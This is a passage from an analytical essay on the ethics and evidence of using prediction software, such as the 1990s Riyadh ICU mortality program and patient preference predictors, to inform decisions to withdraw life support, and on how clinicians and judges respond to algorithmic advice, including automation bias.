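Coakley (1994), a consultant in intensive care, objected to this kind of reasoning in *Human side to death computer*. He agreed that pointless treatment is inhumane and that knowing how similar patients had fared could help doctors, but he wrote that any saving of money should be incidental to the patient's well-being. In the formula, this amounts to setting C at zero, which protects the patient being treated but leaves out patients who never get a bed.

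### Glasgow and the German "death computer"

The program did much worse in Glasgow. Hope and Plenderleith (1995), in *The Riyadh-Intensive-Care-Program Mortality Prediction Algorithm*, found that 24 of the 119 patients the program predicted would die recovered well enough to go home. They concluded that doctors could not use it in decisions about patients.

The last column of the table gives the largest ratio of A to B at which stopping treatment after a prediction of death would have been justified, ignoring any shortage of beds. This ratio is the number of correct predictions of death divided by the number of false ones.

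| Test | Patients | Predicted to die | Survived despite the prediction | Share who died | Largest ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobs and colleagues, 1992 | 1,155 | 33 or 34 | 2 or 3 | 91–94% | 10 to 15 |
| Atkinson, 1994 | 3,600 | 137 | 6 | 96% | 22 |
| Hope and Plenderleith, 1995 | 617 | 119 | 24 | 80% | 4 |

Someone who thinks wrongly stopping treatment is 19 times as bad as wrongly continuing it could have accepted the program in London but not in Glasgow. The tests did not all count deaths over the same period, so small differences between their results mean little, but the difference between London and Glasgow is large enough to matter.

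The program also reached Germany, where critics called it the *Todescomputer*, or death computer. The medical journal Deutsches Ärzteblatt used the word in a headline in 1997, and lawyers were still writing about computer prognosis in 1999. According to *Clinical decision-making and secondary findings in systems medicine* (Fischer, Brothers and colleagues, 2016), doctors, ethicists and politicians joined the debate, and many critics objected to considering economic factors in decisions to withdraw treatment.

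The economic part came from a second score, the Therapeutic Intervention Scoring System, which measures how much treatment and nursing a patient needs and so roughly what her care costs. The software put this score next to her prognosis in a "cost-performance profile", which was supposed to show when the cost of treatment was out of proportion to her chance of survival. Fischer and colleagues say that the program came from England in the 1990s and used data from several hundred thousand people. But the 1988 paper shows that the rules for predicting death came from Riyadh, were based on 100 patients, and did not include treatment intensity or cost.

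Cost affects what people do about a prediction of death, but not how accurate the prediction is. Chang and Bihari calculated that 136 patients at Guy's who were predicted to die had cost £1,635,000, about a sixth of the unit's spending. If treatment had stopped on the day of the prediction and the patients had died the next day, the hospital would have saved £745,213, enough to treat 500 uncomplicated heart-surgery patients. Six of the 136 survived, so anyone who would have stopped treatment to save the money has to say what those lives were worth. Anyone who uses a cost-performance profile to make the decision implicitly puts a value on the patient's life, and the family may never find out.

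In a defence that Fischer and colleagues quote, Chang told doctors that when the program predicted death, they should first check the data for errors and then try any treatment that might still make a substantial difference. They should begin to discuss withdrawing treatment with the relatives and staff only if there was no such treatment or it failed. The procedure is sensible, but it depends on doctors having the time and willingness to look for reasons why the program might be wrong.

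By 1997, Chang was telling a congress that the algorithm needed further refinement (Williams, 1997, *Ethical issues a major focus as Canada hosts intensive and critical care*). He also defined futility as "prolonging the process of dying at great expense", a definition that includes cost. Fischer and colleagues write that in some later studies up to 41 percent of patients predicted to die survived, and that the program ultimately failed.

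### Predictions that make themselves true

If doctors keep treating 1,000 patients who each have a 90 percent risk of dying, about 100 survive, which shows that the predictions were accurate but not certain. If the hospital stops treating all 1,000, they all die, and someone reading the records later could conclude that such patients never survive.

The threshold formula needs the risk of death if treatment continues, but hospital records also include deaths that followed a decision to stop. If designers refit the model to records that include those deaths, it will give similar patients a risk close to 100 percent, and stopping will seem justified even to someone who accepts a ratio of 99 to 1. The weights for age or failing kidneys may also rise, which would push some less severely ill patients over the threshold.

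Doctors' own predictions of death can also lead to decisions to stop treatment, without any computer model. Cohen, Bewley and colleagues note in *Guidelines for Limitation of Treatment for Adults Requiring Intensive Care* that the vast majority of deaths in intensive care follow a decision to withhold or withdraw treatment. So even a model of patient outcomes partly reflects doctors' judgements, much as a model of crime fitted to arrests partly reflects police decisions. *Clinician predictions of intensive care unit mortality* reports that doctors withdrew ventilators, dialysis and drugs to support blood pressure more often when they had predicted a chance of survival below 10 percent. The link between such predictions and later limits on life support was stronger for patients whose organs were in better condition. Some of the doctors' predictions may have been right for reasons that the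 scores of organ function missed, but this could not be checked once treatment had stopped.

Chang and colleagues acknowledged in 1988 that a computer's predictions can be self-fulfilling, but answered that doctors' predictions are just as self-fulfilling. In one case in their paper, doctors had judged a patient's prognosis to be hopeless, but used the program to justify continuing to do everything they could for him, and he survived. If the doctors had acted on their own forecast, he would have died and the forecast would have seemed correct.

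The 1992 test suggests another way predictions could go wrong unnoticed. Its false predictions came late in the series, and Jacobs and colleagues thought a change in the unit's antibiotic policy might explain them. Perhaps patients who would once have died were now recovering. If doctors had been stopping treatment whenever the program predicted death, those patients would have died, and nobody would have learned that the predictions were out of date.

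Testing a program without letting doctors act on its predictions, as the doctors in Riyadh did, removes part of the problem. But doctors can see for themselves that a patient's organs are failing. If they use their own judgement to stop treating the patients the program predicted would die, deaths that their decisions helped cause will count as correct predictions. Leaving those patients out of the data doesn't solve this, because they tend to be sicker than those whose treatment continued, and a model fitted without them may underestimate the danger of severe illness.

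### Prediction in 2025 and 2026

Newer models use far more data than the Riyadh program did, and they are better at ranking patients by risk. If someone picks one intensive care patient who died and one who survived, machine learning gives the higher risk to the one who died 88 percent of the time, according to a result Beil and colleagues cite. Conventional scores do so 78 percent of the time or less. But a model could rank every patient correctly and still give a 95 percent risk of death to people who die only 80 percent of the time. A doctor who relied on the threshold formula would then stop treatment too early.

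In 2019, Beil and colleagues wrote that no hospital was routinely using AI for prognosis. De Lazzaro, Barletta and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, reviewed research published up to the end of 2025 and found many promising models, mostly fitted to old records from a single hospital. The models generally perform worse at other hospitals. Few have been tested in a trial on new patients, and a more accurate prediction does not necessarily lead to better care.

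Much of the recent work aims to detect problems early enough to treat them. Researchers have built models to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, up to 48 hours before it begins, and to estimate when a patient can safely come off a ventilator. Al Aseri (2025), reviewing intensive care in Saudi Arabia, where the Riyadh program began, lists automated note-taking and early warnings among the main uses of AI. A false sepsis alarm can lead to unnecessary tests or drugs. It is still much less dangerous than a false prediction that treatment is hopeless, because doctors respond to the alarm by doing more for the patient and can usually see whether she improves.

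De Lazzaro and colleagues describe intensive-care AI as support for clinical decisions, with no legal autonomy. Even the systems that learn to recommend ventilator settings have mostly been tested on stored data. The European Union's AI Act classifies many of these tools as high-risk, a category that requires human oversight. An order to stop the woman's ventilator would therefore still have to come from a doctor, as Nicholson said in 1994, and the doctor would need a reason for choosing one threshold over another.

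## What is dehumanising about a computed decision?

Suppose a hospital has an outcome model that is accurate for patients like the woman on the ventilator, and a threshold she would have accepted. Many people would still call it dehumanising if an order from the software ended her treatment with no doctor involved, but they could mean different things. They could mean that the hospital treated her as a set of numbers, that the software had no understanding of death and no feelings about it, or that her children had nobody to hold responsible. Or they could be thinking of the staff, who may stop feeling that they have done anything when a patient dies. A hospital could fix one of these problems without fixing the others.

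### Mere numbers

The young woman at the fair asked how a psychology department could tell what she was like from mere numbers. Dawes answers that it couldn't, and that an interview wouldn't have helped. Her grade average sums up three and a half years of work, marked by professors who are unlikely to have all been biased against her. A half-hour interview, or ten minutes with her folder, gives the department much less evidence. He thinks an institution dehumanises people more by treating them unfairly than by not meeting them. He remarks that some of the worst doctors talk to their patients at length and grieve at their funerals, but read no medical journals and order few tests.

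Dawes also warns against exceptions. If a department admits an applicant with a low score because of her special talent, it automatically rejects someone with a higher score, who may have had an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for. In 1970 he suggested that his university use a points system to share out cuts in fellowships between departments, and was told that "you can't systemize human judgment". Six months later the committee adopted such a system because it realised it could not defend cuts based on intuition.

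This argument is persuasive where people compete for a fixed number of places. Stopping life support is different, at least while there are enough beds, because a doctor who makes an exception for the woman takes nothing from anyone else. She has also told her children what kind of life she would accept. If the formula leaves that out and nobody else considers it, the hospital fails Dawes's own test of treating her fairly.

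An accurate formula can be unfair in another way. Imagine two patients with identical measurements, only one of whom has community health insurance. If the Bahir Dar formula gives the insured patient an 86 percent risk of death, it gives the uninsured patient 91 percent. If treatment ends above 90 percent, only the uninsured patient loses hers. Both predictions may be correct, but she would lose treatment because uninsured people have tended to die more often, perhaps because they reached hospital later. She could reasonably object that this has nothing to do with her, whereas her breathing rate is at least a fact about her own body. So the complaint is strongest when a number stands for a group the patient belongs to, or when the formula omits what sets her apart from that group.

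### Judges who have never felt pain

In a 1976 book, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote that a computer's intelligence must always be alien to genuine human concerns. He thought it obscene even to ask what a judge or psychiatrist knows that people could not tell a computer. He allowed that a computer might sometimes reach the correct decision, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". In his view, computers are outsiders to human affairs, much as a foreigner can be an outsider to another culture.

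Moor replies that Weizenbaum confuses a lack of information with a lack of competence. A visiting doctor may be better at treating disease than anyone in the community she visits, and a computer that can never catch a bacterial infection may be very good at deciding how to treat one. There may be good reasons to deny outsiders the power to decide, but an informed outsider can still be competent.

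Moor also finds it unclear what Weizenbaum means by "bases". If he means the machine's internal workings, Moor replies that people regularly judge one another competent without knowing what goes on inside each other's heads. If he means the reasons a machine could give, those could be good, such as detailed legal precedents or even a superb theory of justice, though Moor accepts that computers may never produce such reasons.

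The comparison with a visiting doctor works well for infections, because doctor and patient both want the infection gone. It works less well for deciding whether the woman should go on living with severe disabilities, because people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about that. Moor himself says computers should never decide what people's basic goals and values are, or how to rank them, and his examples of such goals include promoting life and reducing suffering.

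Moor thinks this limit leaves computers plenty to do, because people rarely change their basic goals. In intensive care the limit is severe, because the threshold for stopping treatment depends on a ratio of harms that compares loss of life with suffering, and patients weigh these differently. So under Moor's rule, a computer may estimate the woman's risk of death but may not choose the ratio.

Whoever does choose it need not have felt what the patient feels. A 30-year-old doctor has never been 70 or spent two weeks on a ventilator, but can ask the patient or her children what matters to her. Feelings can also mislead, as they might have with the transplant surgeon who liked some patients more than others.

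Still, people often want someone to understand what is happening to them, even when that won't change the outcome. A family would remember whether the doctor who stopped treatment seemed to understand what that meant, even if another doctor would have stopped it at the same hour for the same reasons. This is a good reason for someone who understands death to take part in the decision and be with the family, but it doesn't justify having that person estimate the risk by intuition when a formula does it better.

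### Nobody to answer

When the woman's children ask why her treatment ended, they want information, but they also want to be given reasons. Giving people reasons treats them as able to judge whether the reasons are good enough. If nobody at the hospital offers any, the children are treated as if their mother had died in a storm, where nobody made a decision that needed justifying.

A computer makes it easier for people to avoid giving reasons for their decisions. Moor imagines a company spokesman who announces that a computer has decided to lay off a fifth of the staff, when the computer only listed the fifth with the least seniority. The announcement hides that managers chose to cut jobs and to select by seniority. Moor says that people should not accept "the computer says so" as a reason unless someone has rigorously tested the computer's competence at the task.

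He adds that it can be dehumanising for computers to make decisions that people should make, and also for people to make decisions that computers should make. Doctors who trust their own guesses about a patient's chances, when a tested model would have been more accurate, may also be failing to treat that patient as she deserves.

In Moor's example, the managers are the ones who give no explanation. A human committee can also turn someone down without explaining why, while the medical program MYCIN could display the reasoning behind each of its recommendations. So the children's complaint is about an institution that provides nobody to explain its decision, and a hospital could address that complaint while still using a model.

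### The moral buffer

Cummings calls software that weakens its users' sense of moral agency a "moral buffer", because it comes between them and the consequences of their actions. One of her examples is the APACHE score. Using it, a doctor could tell herself that the computer, not she, had decided to turn off life support.

This would be bad for the doctor, who loses her sense of having acted, and possibly worse for her patients, because a doctor who feels she is doing nothing has little reason to hesitate. But distance from the decision can also help medical staff. Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, in *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (2025), note that making contentious decisions about patients' lives distresses doctors and nurses, and suggest that programs for predicting death might reduce this distress.

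Cummings thus fears something that looks a lot like what Laakasuo and colleagues hope for. The difference is why the doctor feels better. She may be relieved that an accurate model agrees with her, because she is then less likely to be making a terrible mistake. That seems harmless, since she still knows she is the one stopping treatment. If she is relieved because she thinks the computer stopped it, the software has become a moral buffer.

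### If no computer ever decides

If the impossibility argument is right, no computer decided whether the woman would live, so the objection must be to what people did. Researchers chose the formula's inputs and managers chose its threshold, perhaps years earlier and in another city. The managers let its results take effect without anyone looking at her case.

The complaint about numbers still applies after this change and may even be stronger. Software cannot be inconsiderate, but the managers could have arranged for someone to hear what she had told her children, and they chose not to. The complaint is about people who decide others' cases by formula when they could have looked more closely, so it would apply equally to a nurse working through a rule with pencil and paper.

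The complaint about feeling is wrong as stated, because the researchers and managers know what death is, and some of them have probably lost a parent. An objector can still say that none of them applied that understanding to this patient, but people make the same objection to a minister who closes a hospital.

If people are involved in the decision, the children's complaint can no longer be that nobody could answer them, because several people could and ought to. The moral buffer rests on a mistake if computers never decide, because a doctor who says that the computer decided is then wrong. Pointing this out to her might help, but the delegation claim would give her a new excuse, since she could say instead that the designer decided.

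### Gifts, crosswords and life support

Some tasks seem wrong to hand over even to someone who would do them better. Kuflik gives the examples of choosing a present for a friend and solving the daily crossword. Moor describes a computer that makes a person's life worse by deciding, competently, which shoe she should put on first each morning. Kuflik concludes that how an outcome is produced, and by whom, can matter, and that a meaningful life requires people to use their own faculties and to connect with others.

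His point also counts against human substitutes, since a personal shopper can spoil a present as thoroughly as software can. But the point only partly fits life support. Children can express their attention to their mother by making the decision themselves, as they can by choosing her a present, and they might feel they had failed her if they left it to anyone else. However, a badly chosen present does little harm if the giver took trouble over it, whereas a mistake about life support can end her life, however lovingly her children made it.

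If the woman is unconscious and nobody knows her wishes, someone has to decide for her, and it matters a great deal how well they can tell what she would have wanted.

### Predicting what an unconscious patient would want

When a patient can't decide, doctors in most American states turn to a relative or another surrogate, who is supposed to make the decision the patient would have made. Ethicists call this standard substituted judgement. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* contrasts it with the best-interests standard, under which the surrogate chooses what would be best for the patient overall. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits substituted judgement into the factual question of what the patient would have decided and the moral claim that this is what ought to happen.

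A statistical model can predict what a patient would choose about as well as relatives can. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) begins with a review of 16 studies. In these, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates answered questions about 151 hypothetical situations, nearly all involving treatment the patient would need to stay alive. The surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly about 68 percent of the time. They did no better if the patient had picked them as surrogate, or if the two had discussed the patient's wishes. Several studies found that doctors did worse.

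Shalowitz and colleagues then used surveys of Americans to write a very simple rule. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if she has at least a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and will refuse it otherwise. They applied the rule to the situations in the studies that it covered and that had the necessary data. The rule was right 78.5 percent of the time, and the surrogates 78.4 percent.

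On the same questions, the rule and the surrogates were equally accurate. The rule's 78 percent against the surrogates' 68 percent doesn't show that the rule is much better, because the lower figure covers all the situations, including many that the rule was not applied to and that were probably harder.

Even if a rule and a patient's relatives are right equally often, they can differ in ways that matter to individual patients. In one survey, 75 percent of 1,311 adults said they would not want to stay alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule predicts refusal for everyone in that state, so it is right 75 percent of the time. Suppose that relatives are also right 75 percent of the time, and that they are as good with unusual patients as with typical ones. Among 100 patients, they would be right about 56 of the 75 who would refuse treatment and 19 of the 25 who would want it. The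 rule would be right about the same total number, but it would be wrong about all 25 who would want treatment, and each of those mistakes would end the life of someone who wanted to go on living. The young woman at the fair could have expressed her complaint as a worry about what a formula does to people who differ from most others.

More data could improve the predictions. Shalowitz and colleagues wanted to find out which characteristics go with which preferences, so that a computer could base its prediction on people similar to the patient. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* recounts that the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler set out a full proposal in 2014, with large surveys to record people's age, ethnicity, religion, education and much else, along with the treatment they would want in various situations. Such a model would predict correctly for more of the unusual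 patients, but partly by using a person's ethnicity or religion, which many people would find more offensive than a rule that treats everyone alike.

Shalowitz and colleagues suggested that doctors could show a predictor's result to the family, follow it instead of asking the family, or let people say in advance which they would prefer. In Scientific American's *Motherboard Knows Best*, Dan Brock, the director of medical ethics at Harvard Medical School, replied that a better predictor is not necessarily one that doctors should use. Many patients want their family to have a say, however accurate the family's predictions are. Wendler, who had worked on both the rule and the later proposal, said he saw the computer as a guide for relatives, not a replacement.

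Brock's reply is stronger than it may look, because a predictor is meant to respect the patient's wishes, including her wishes about who decides. If she would rather have her daughter guess wrongly than have a computer guess correctly, a hospital that follows the computer overrides her wishes. Asking people in advance would solve this for those who answer, but most people never write down instructions about their care, so hospitals would still need a default.

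Other critics objected that a prediction from group statistics, even an accurate one, does not respect the patient as an individual. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend a predictor meant to avoid this, a language model that would be further trained on the patient's own writing and other records about her. They have not yet finished and formally tested a prototype, but they cite another team's similar system, which was right up to 70.6 percent of the time. That team called this at least as good as typical surrogates, though the comparison means little unless both answered the same questions.

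Two members of that team, Starke and Jox, had criticised the idea, arguing that a language model cannot understand the personal reasoning behind a patient's preferences, which relatives know from years of shared life. Earp and colleagues reply that this depends on what "understand" means, and that people don't always reason their way to their preferences. The reply seems right about prediction, since a son may know what his mother would choose without knowing why. But it doesn't address the objection of a patient who wanted someone who knew her to make the decision.

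Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that the personalised predictor is unnecessary if the woman's messages reveal what she would want, because people can read the messages themselves, with more of their context. If the messages don't reveal it, the predictor can at best give what similar people prefer, worded as if it were her own view. A defender could answer that the evidence may be scattered over thousands of messages, none of them decisive, which no relative could read in one night. That may well be so, but then her children couldn't check the prediction against the messages either.

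Nobody can test these predictors directly on the patients they are for, because those patients cannot say what they want. Researchers have to ask people who can still make decisions what they would want if they were ill. Even a perfect prediction of their answers could be out of date by the time they fall ill. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 percent of patients changed their preferences unpredictably.

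Earp and colleagues mention a use of the predictor that avoids much of this problem. While a person can still decide for herself, it could draft instructions for her future care. She could then correct and approve them, which would make the decision her own.

### What people say in experiments

*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies of Americans and Canadians recruited online. In most, one group read about a person making a life-and-death decision and another read about a computer making it. Participants rated how acceptable it was for that person or computer to decide, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives average ratings from five of these comparisons. The effect size is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings, and psychologists usually call 0.8 large.

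| Decision | Participants | Rating for a person | Rating for a computer | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How a car responds in an emergency | about 240 | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.60 |
| Whether to grant parole | 240 | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| A missile strike that kills four children | about 220 | 2.77 | 1.65 | 1.03 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 226 | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| The same surgery, which succeeds | 214 | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.62 |

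People objected to the computer even when the child recovered, so they were not just blaming it for a bad result. They also rated computers as less able than people to think and, especially, to feel. In most of the studies that measured this, both ratings helped to explain the aversion statistically, which fits Weizenbaum's complaint. But when Bigman and Gray gave the computer an expressive voice and had it claim to feel emotion, participants found it no more acceptable for the computer to decide. They rated its capacity to feel at only 1.95 out of 5, so they hardly believed the claim, and we can learn little from the study about how they would treat a computer they thought could feel.

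In another study, 100 people chose who should decide about the child's surgery. Four chose the computer, 32 chose the doctor, and 64 chose the doctor with advice from the computer.

The study by Laakasuo and colleagues is closer to the woman's case. Its eight experiments, with 5,837 people, were mostly about a man who had been in a coma for five years after a traffic accident and would probably never wake up. Participants rated their moral approval of a decision about his life support from 1 to 7. Among 628 English speakers, approval of switching it off was 0.76 points lower when a robot doctor made the decision than when a human doctor did. Among 301 Czech speakers, it was 0.52 points lower. When the doctor kept life support on, approval did not differ significantly between robot and human doctors.

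Someone who objects to a machine ruling on a human life should object to both decisions, but the participants seem to have objected mainly when the ruling led to a death.

Approval of switching off life support also fell when an AI only made a recommendation and a human doctor decided. People may welcome a computer's advice but not want it to replace a colleague's, which would reconcile this result with the 64 people in Bigman and Gray's study who wanted the doctor to have a computer's advice. In that study the computer was an addition to the doctor, while in these experiments the AI replaced a senior doctor who would otherwise have made the recommendation.

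Some of the aversion looks like ordinary doubt about the machine's competence. In an experiment with 1,089 people, Laakasuo and colleagues described some of the doctors as highly competent. Participants approved of these doctors switching off life support about equally, whether the doctor was a human or a robot. But they now approved more of the human for keeping it on, which doubt about competence doesn't explain. In another experiment, with 1,097 people, participants slightly preferred an AI that could explain its method, but 12 percentage points of extra accuracy were enough to cancel this preference.

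One experiment with 830 people described a conscious, terminally ill patient who repeatedly asked for an end to his suffering. On average, participants still preferred the human doctor to the robot, by 0.43 points. The exception was withdrawing a respirator at his request, where the gap was 0.29 points and not statistically significant. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that the patient's autonomy may remove the aversion to the robot. This makes sense, because a doctor or robot that does what a patient asks is not deciding for him. But the evidence is weak, because the margin of error for the respirator case ran from −0.11 to 0.70, which includes the average gap.

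### Aversion and wrongdoing

These experiments are good evidence of what people think, but people can be averse to something that wrongs nobody. Bigman and Gray leave open whether fear of autonomous machines is misplaced. They say that even misplaced aversions, such as the aversion to vaccines, affect behaviour and policy.

Their last study gives a more specific reason for caution. When the doctor and the computer both had a success rate of 75 percent, only 7 percent of participants chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95 percent and the doctor's was 75 percent, 72 percent did. But when other participants rated either the doctor or the computer alone, a higher success rate made no significant difference to their ratings. If people were averse to the computer because it wronged the patient, it would be strange for that wrong to depend on whether they saw one option or two.

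The experiments also described a computer as making the decision. If computers never make decisions, participants were reacting to something that cannot happen. They might have reacted differently to a story in which hospital managers set a rule years ago and software applied it. They might even have disliked that story more, because managers, unlike software, can be callous.

The patient's own aversion matters more morally than other people's. If the woman would have hated the idea of software ending her treatment, that is a reason not to let it, just as her religious beliefs could be a reason not to give her a blood transfusion. Surveys of strangers are a poor guide to what she would have thought, so the hospital should ask her while she can still answer, or ask her children. If, like the 64 people, she wants a doctor to decide with a computer's advice, she is assuming that the doctor still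 makes the decision after seeing the computer's answer.

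## Does a judge who receives advice still decide?

A hospital can show the model's result to the woman's doctor and leave the decision to him. Whether he still makes the decision himself is partly a question of fact, because researchers can find out how often people change their minds after seeing advice and whether they notice when the advice is wrong.

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the judge's final decision matches the advice, and the override rate is the share in which it doesn't. Accuracy after override is the share of overrides in which the judge turns out to be right.

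How often a judge agrees with a model does not show how much it influences him. Suppose a doctor's decisions match the model's in 90 cases out of 100. He might have made the same 90 decisions without the model and ignored it in the other ten. Or he might have initially disagreed with it in 40 cases and switched to its answer in 30 of them. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, therefore use a measure they call responsiveness, the probability that a judge follows advice that differs from what he would otherwise have done. It is zero in the first scenario and 75 percent in the second. To measure it, researchers need to know what judges would do without advice, so they either ask judges for their decisions before and after they see the advice or compare them with judges who never see it.

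### Forecasts that changed little

In SUPPORT, a large American trial, doctors received forecasts about seriously ill patients and mostly treated them as before. Knaus, Harrell and colleagues (*The SUPPORT Prognostic Model*, 1995) fitted a model to data from 4,301 patients at five hospitals to estimate their chances of surviving 180 days. Connors, Dawson and colleagues (*A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients*, 1995) then ran a trial with another 4,804 patients. Randomly chosen groups of doctors received forecasts of survival, disability and the outcome of resuscitation. A trained nurse also spoke repeatedly with their patients, families and staff to find out what the patients wanted.

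In the trial's forecast group, 40 percent of patients discussed resuscitation with their doctors, compared with 37 percent of the others. Doctors in that group did not write do-not-resuscitate orders more often or earlier. Patients in the forecast group spent 0.97 times as many days in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma before death as the others, with a margin of error from 0.87 to 1.07, so a large reduction is unlikely.

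The doctors may have believed the forecasts and still acted as before, because a forecast changes a decision only if it moves the risk across the doctor's threshold. A doctor who would stop treatment only at a 99 percent risk of death would continue it whether the forecast was 60 percent or 80 percent. Just under half of the patients in the project died within six months, so many of the forecasts were probably in the middle of the range.

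*Decision-aid or Controller?* (Xu and Dean, 2023) summarises two studies of American courts, one of bail by Imai and colleagues and one of sentencing by Stevenson and Doleac. Both found that risk scores also had little overall effect on judges' decisions there. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) attributes such results largely to differences between judges, some of whom follow the scores much more than others. It also cites a study in which judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for black defendants than for white ones, which widened the racial gap in detention.

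The bail study took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a single judge saw scores only in even-numbered cases. Raji and Liu object that a judge who sees scores half the time may ignore them to treat everyone alike. In one of their models, a judge follows the scores only when they appear in more than a certain share of cases. If that share were 60 percent, the trial would show no effect, but the judge would follow every score once the court provided them in all cases. Nobody has shown that the Dane County judge behaved this way, but the trial can't rule it out.

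### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

It would be unethical to deliberately give wrong scores to people handling real reports of child abuse, but a software fault once gave them some. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began showing its hotline staff a score from 1 to 20 for each report, to help them decide whether to investigate. If the score for the risk that a child would have to leave home was 18 or higher, the software labelled the investigation "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The software sometimes misread facts about a family as zero, so some scores were too high or too low, though usually not by much.

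De-Arteaga and colleagues later worked out what the scores should have been. Staff had investigated 66 percent of all reports with the mandatory label, but only 57 percent of those given it by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30 percent of the rest. Among the families investigated, more than half of those with underestimated scores received services, compared with 15 percent of the others.

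The staff paid some attention to the software. Before it arrived, they investigated 58 percent of the reports that would have deserved the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71 percent. They had heard the caller and could look up the family's records themselves, and they seem to have corrected many individual scores without discovering the fault that caused the errors.

A family whose correct score was 17 may well have needed a visit, so the 57 percent is not an error rate. A more serious limitation is that these staff had learned to judge reports before the scores existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people who start work after the software arrives will do as well.

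Judges in Maryland received recommended sentences that sometimes contained mistakes by the people who prepared them. According to a study De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, the judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too harsh, but for violent offences they were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly lenient.

### The picture on the USS Vincennes

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite having evidence against it. It can lead people to act on a false alarm, or to do nothing about a real problem because the machine gave no alarm.

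In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a defence system that could track and target aircraft automatically. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the crews of two nearby warships had correctly identified the plane as civilian but did not dispute the Vincennes's identification. Their captains thought the cruiser's crew had information from Aegis that they themselves lacked. An officer on one of the ships later said that the Vincennes always behaved "as though her picture was better".

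This kind of bias is hard to resist because it is usually sensible to defer to someone with better information. The captains had good evidence of their own, but seem to have assumed that a more sophisticated system must have detected something that outweighed it. The hotline staff were in a better position because they could open the records behind a score. If the woman's doctor sees only "92 percent" on a screen, he is more like the captains. He may think she looks better today, then conclude that the model must have used information he doesn't have.

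People can also learn to distrust a machine too much. An operator of the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine saw so many cryptic error messages that she got used to ignoring them. As a result, she didn't notice when the machine was about to give an overdose.

### Doctors who see good and bad advice

Older experiments suggested that doctors are very easy to mislead. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from about 80 percent to 20 percent, and that of very experienced ones from 82 to 46 percent. Because the researchers simulated the AI, the experiment measured trust in a supposed AI rather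 than the effects of a real one.

Doctors did better in two more recent experiments, though not in every respect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatologists and trainees each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw a language model's answers with sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Doctors accepted the model's correction 64.3 percent of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and kept their answer 64.6 percent of the time when they were right and it was wrong.

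That second figure combines two very different results. Doctors kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported the model's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the doctors rated the sources themselves, so some may have found a source convincing because they already believed the answer. Still, the sources, which are supposed to help people check advice, may have made wrong advice harder to reject.

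In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested 228 American critical-care doctors on six difficult cases of sepsis. The doctors chose doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. Five sepsis experts had rated every option beforehand. Without advice, doctors chose a best-rated treatment 47.1 percent of the time. With a single recommendation from AI software, they did so 56.3 percent of the time, although this gain could be due to chance. If they had always followed the recommendation, they would have chosen a best-rated treatment only 31.8 percent of the time.

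So the doctors improved, or at least got no worse, when given rather bad advice. They chose exactly the recommended treatment in 26.8 percent of cases, whereas doctors without advice happened to choose it in 8 percent. This increase was about as large for poor recommendations as for good ones, which looks like automation bias. But many doctors who saw a poor recommendation chose slightly more or less fluid or drug than it suggested, and those treatments were often good. Sivaraman and colleagues think the recommendation made doctors reconsider the case. One participant wrote that it felt as if someone were watching and judging the decision.

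Other doctors in the experiment saw a list of treatments to avoid. When the list wrongly included good treatments, they chose those treatments 4.1 percent of the time, compared with 15.5 percent for doctors without advice. This kind of mistake would be hard to notice on a ward, because the software did not recommend the treatment the doctor gives instead.

More explanation doesn't reliably help people tell good advice from bad. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), misleading answers from a language model often left doctors' diagnoses unchanged or made them worse, and showing the doctors its reasoning did not reduce the effect. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compares four ways of displaying advice. Two of them differed in how much participants followed the advice overall, but not in how well participants could spot the errors. With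 one display, participants followed 67.8 percent of the correct advice and rejected 43.8 percent of the incorrect advice. With the other, they followed 77.4 percent and rejected 35.4 percent.

### When overriding pays

A judge who always follows a model adds nothing to its decisions, but one who overrides it freely may lose the accuracy it was meant to provide, since formulas often predict better than experts.

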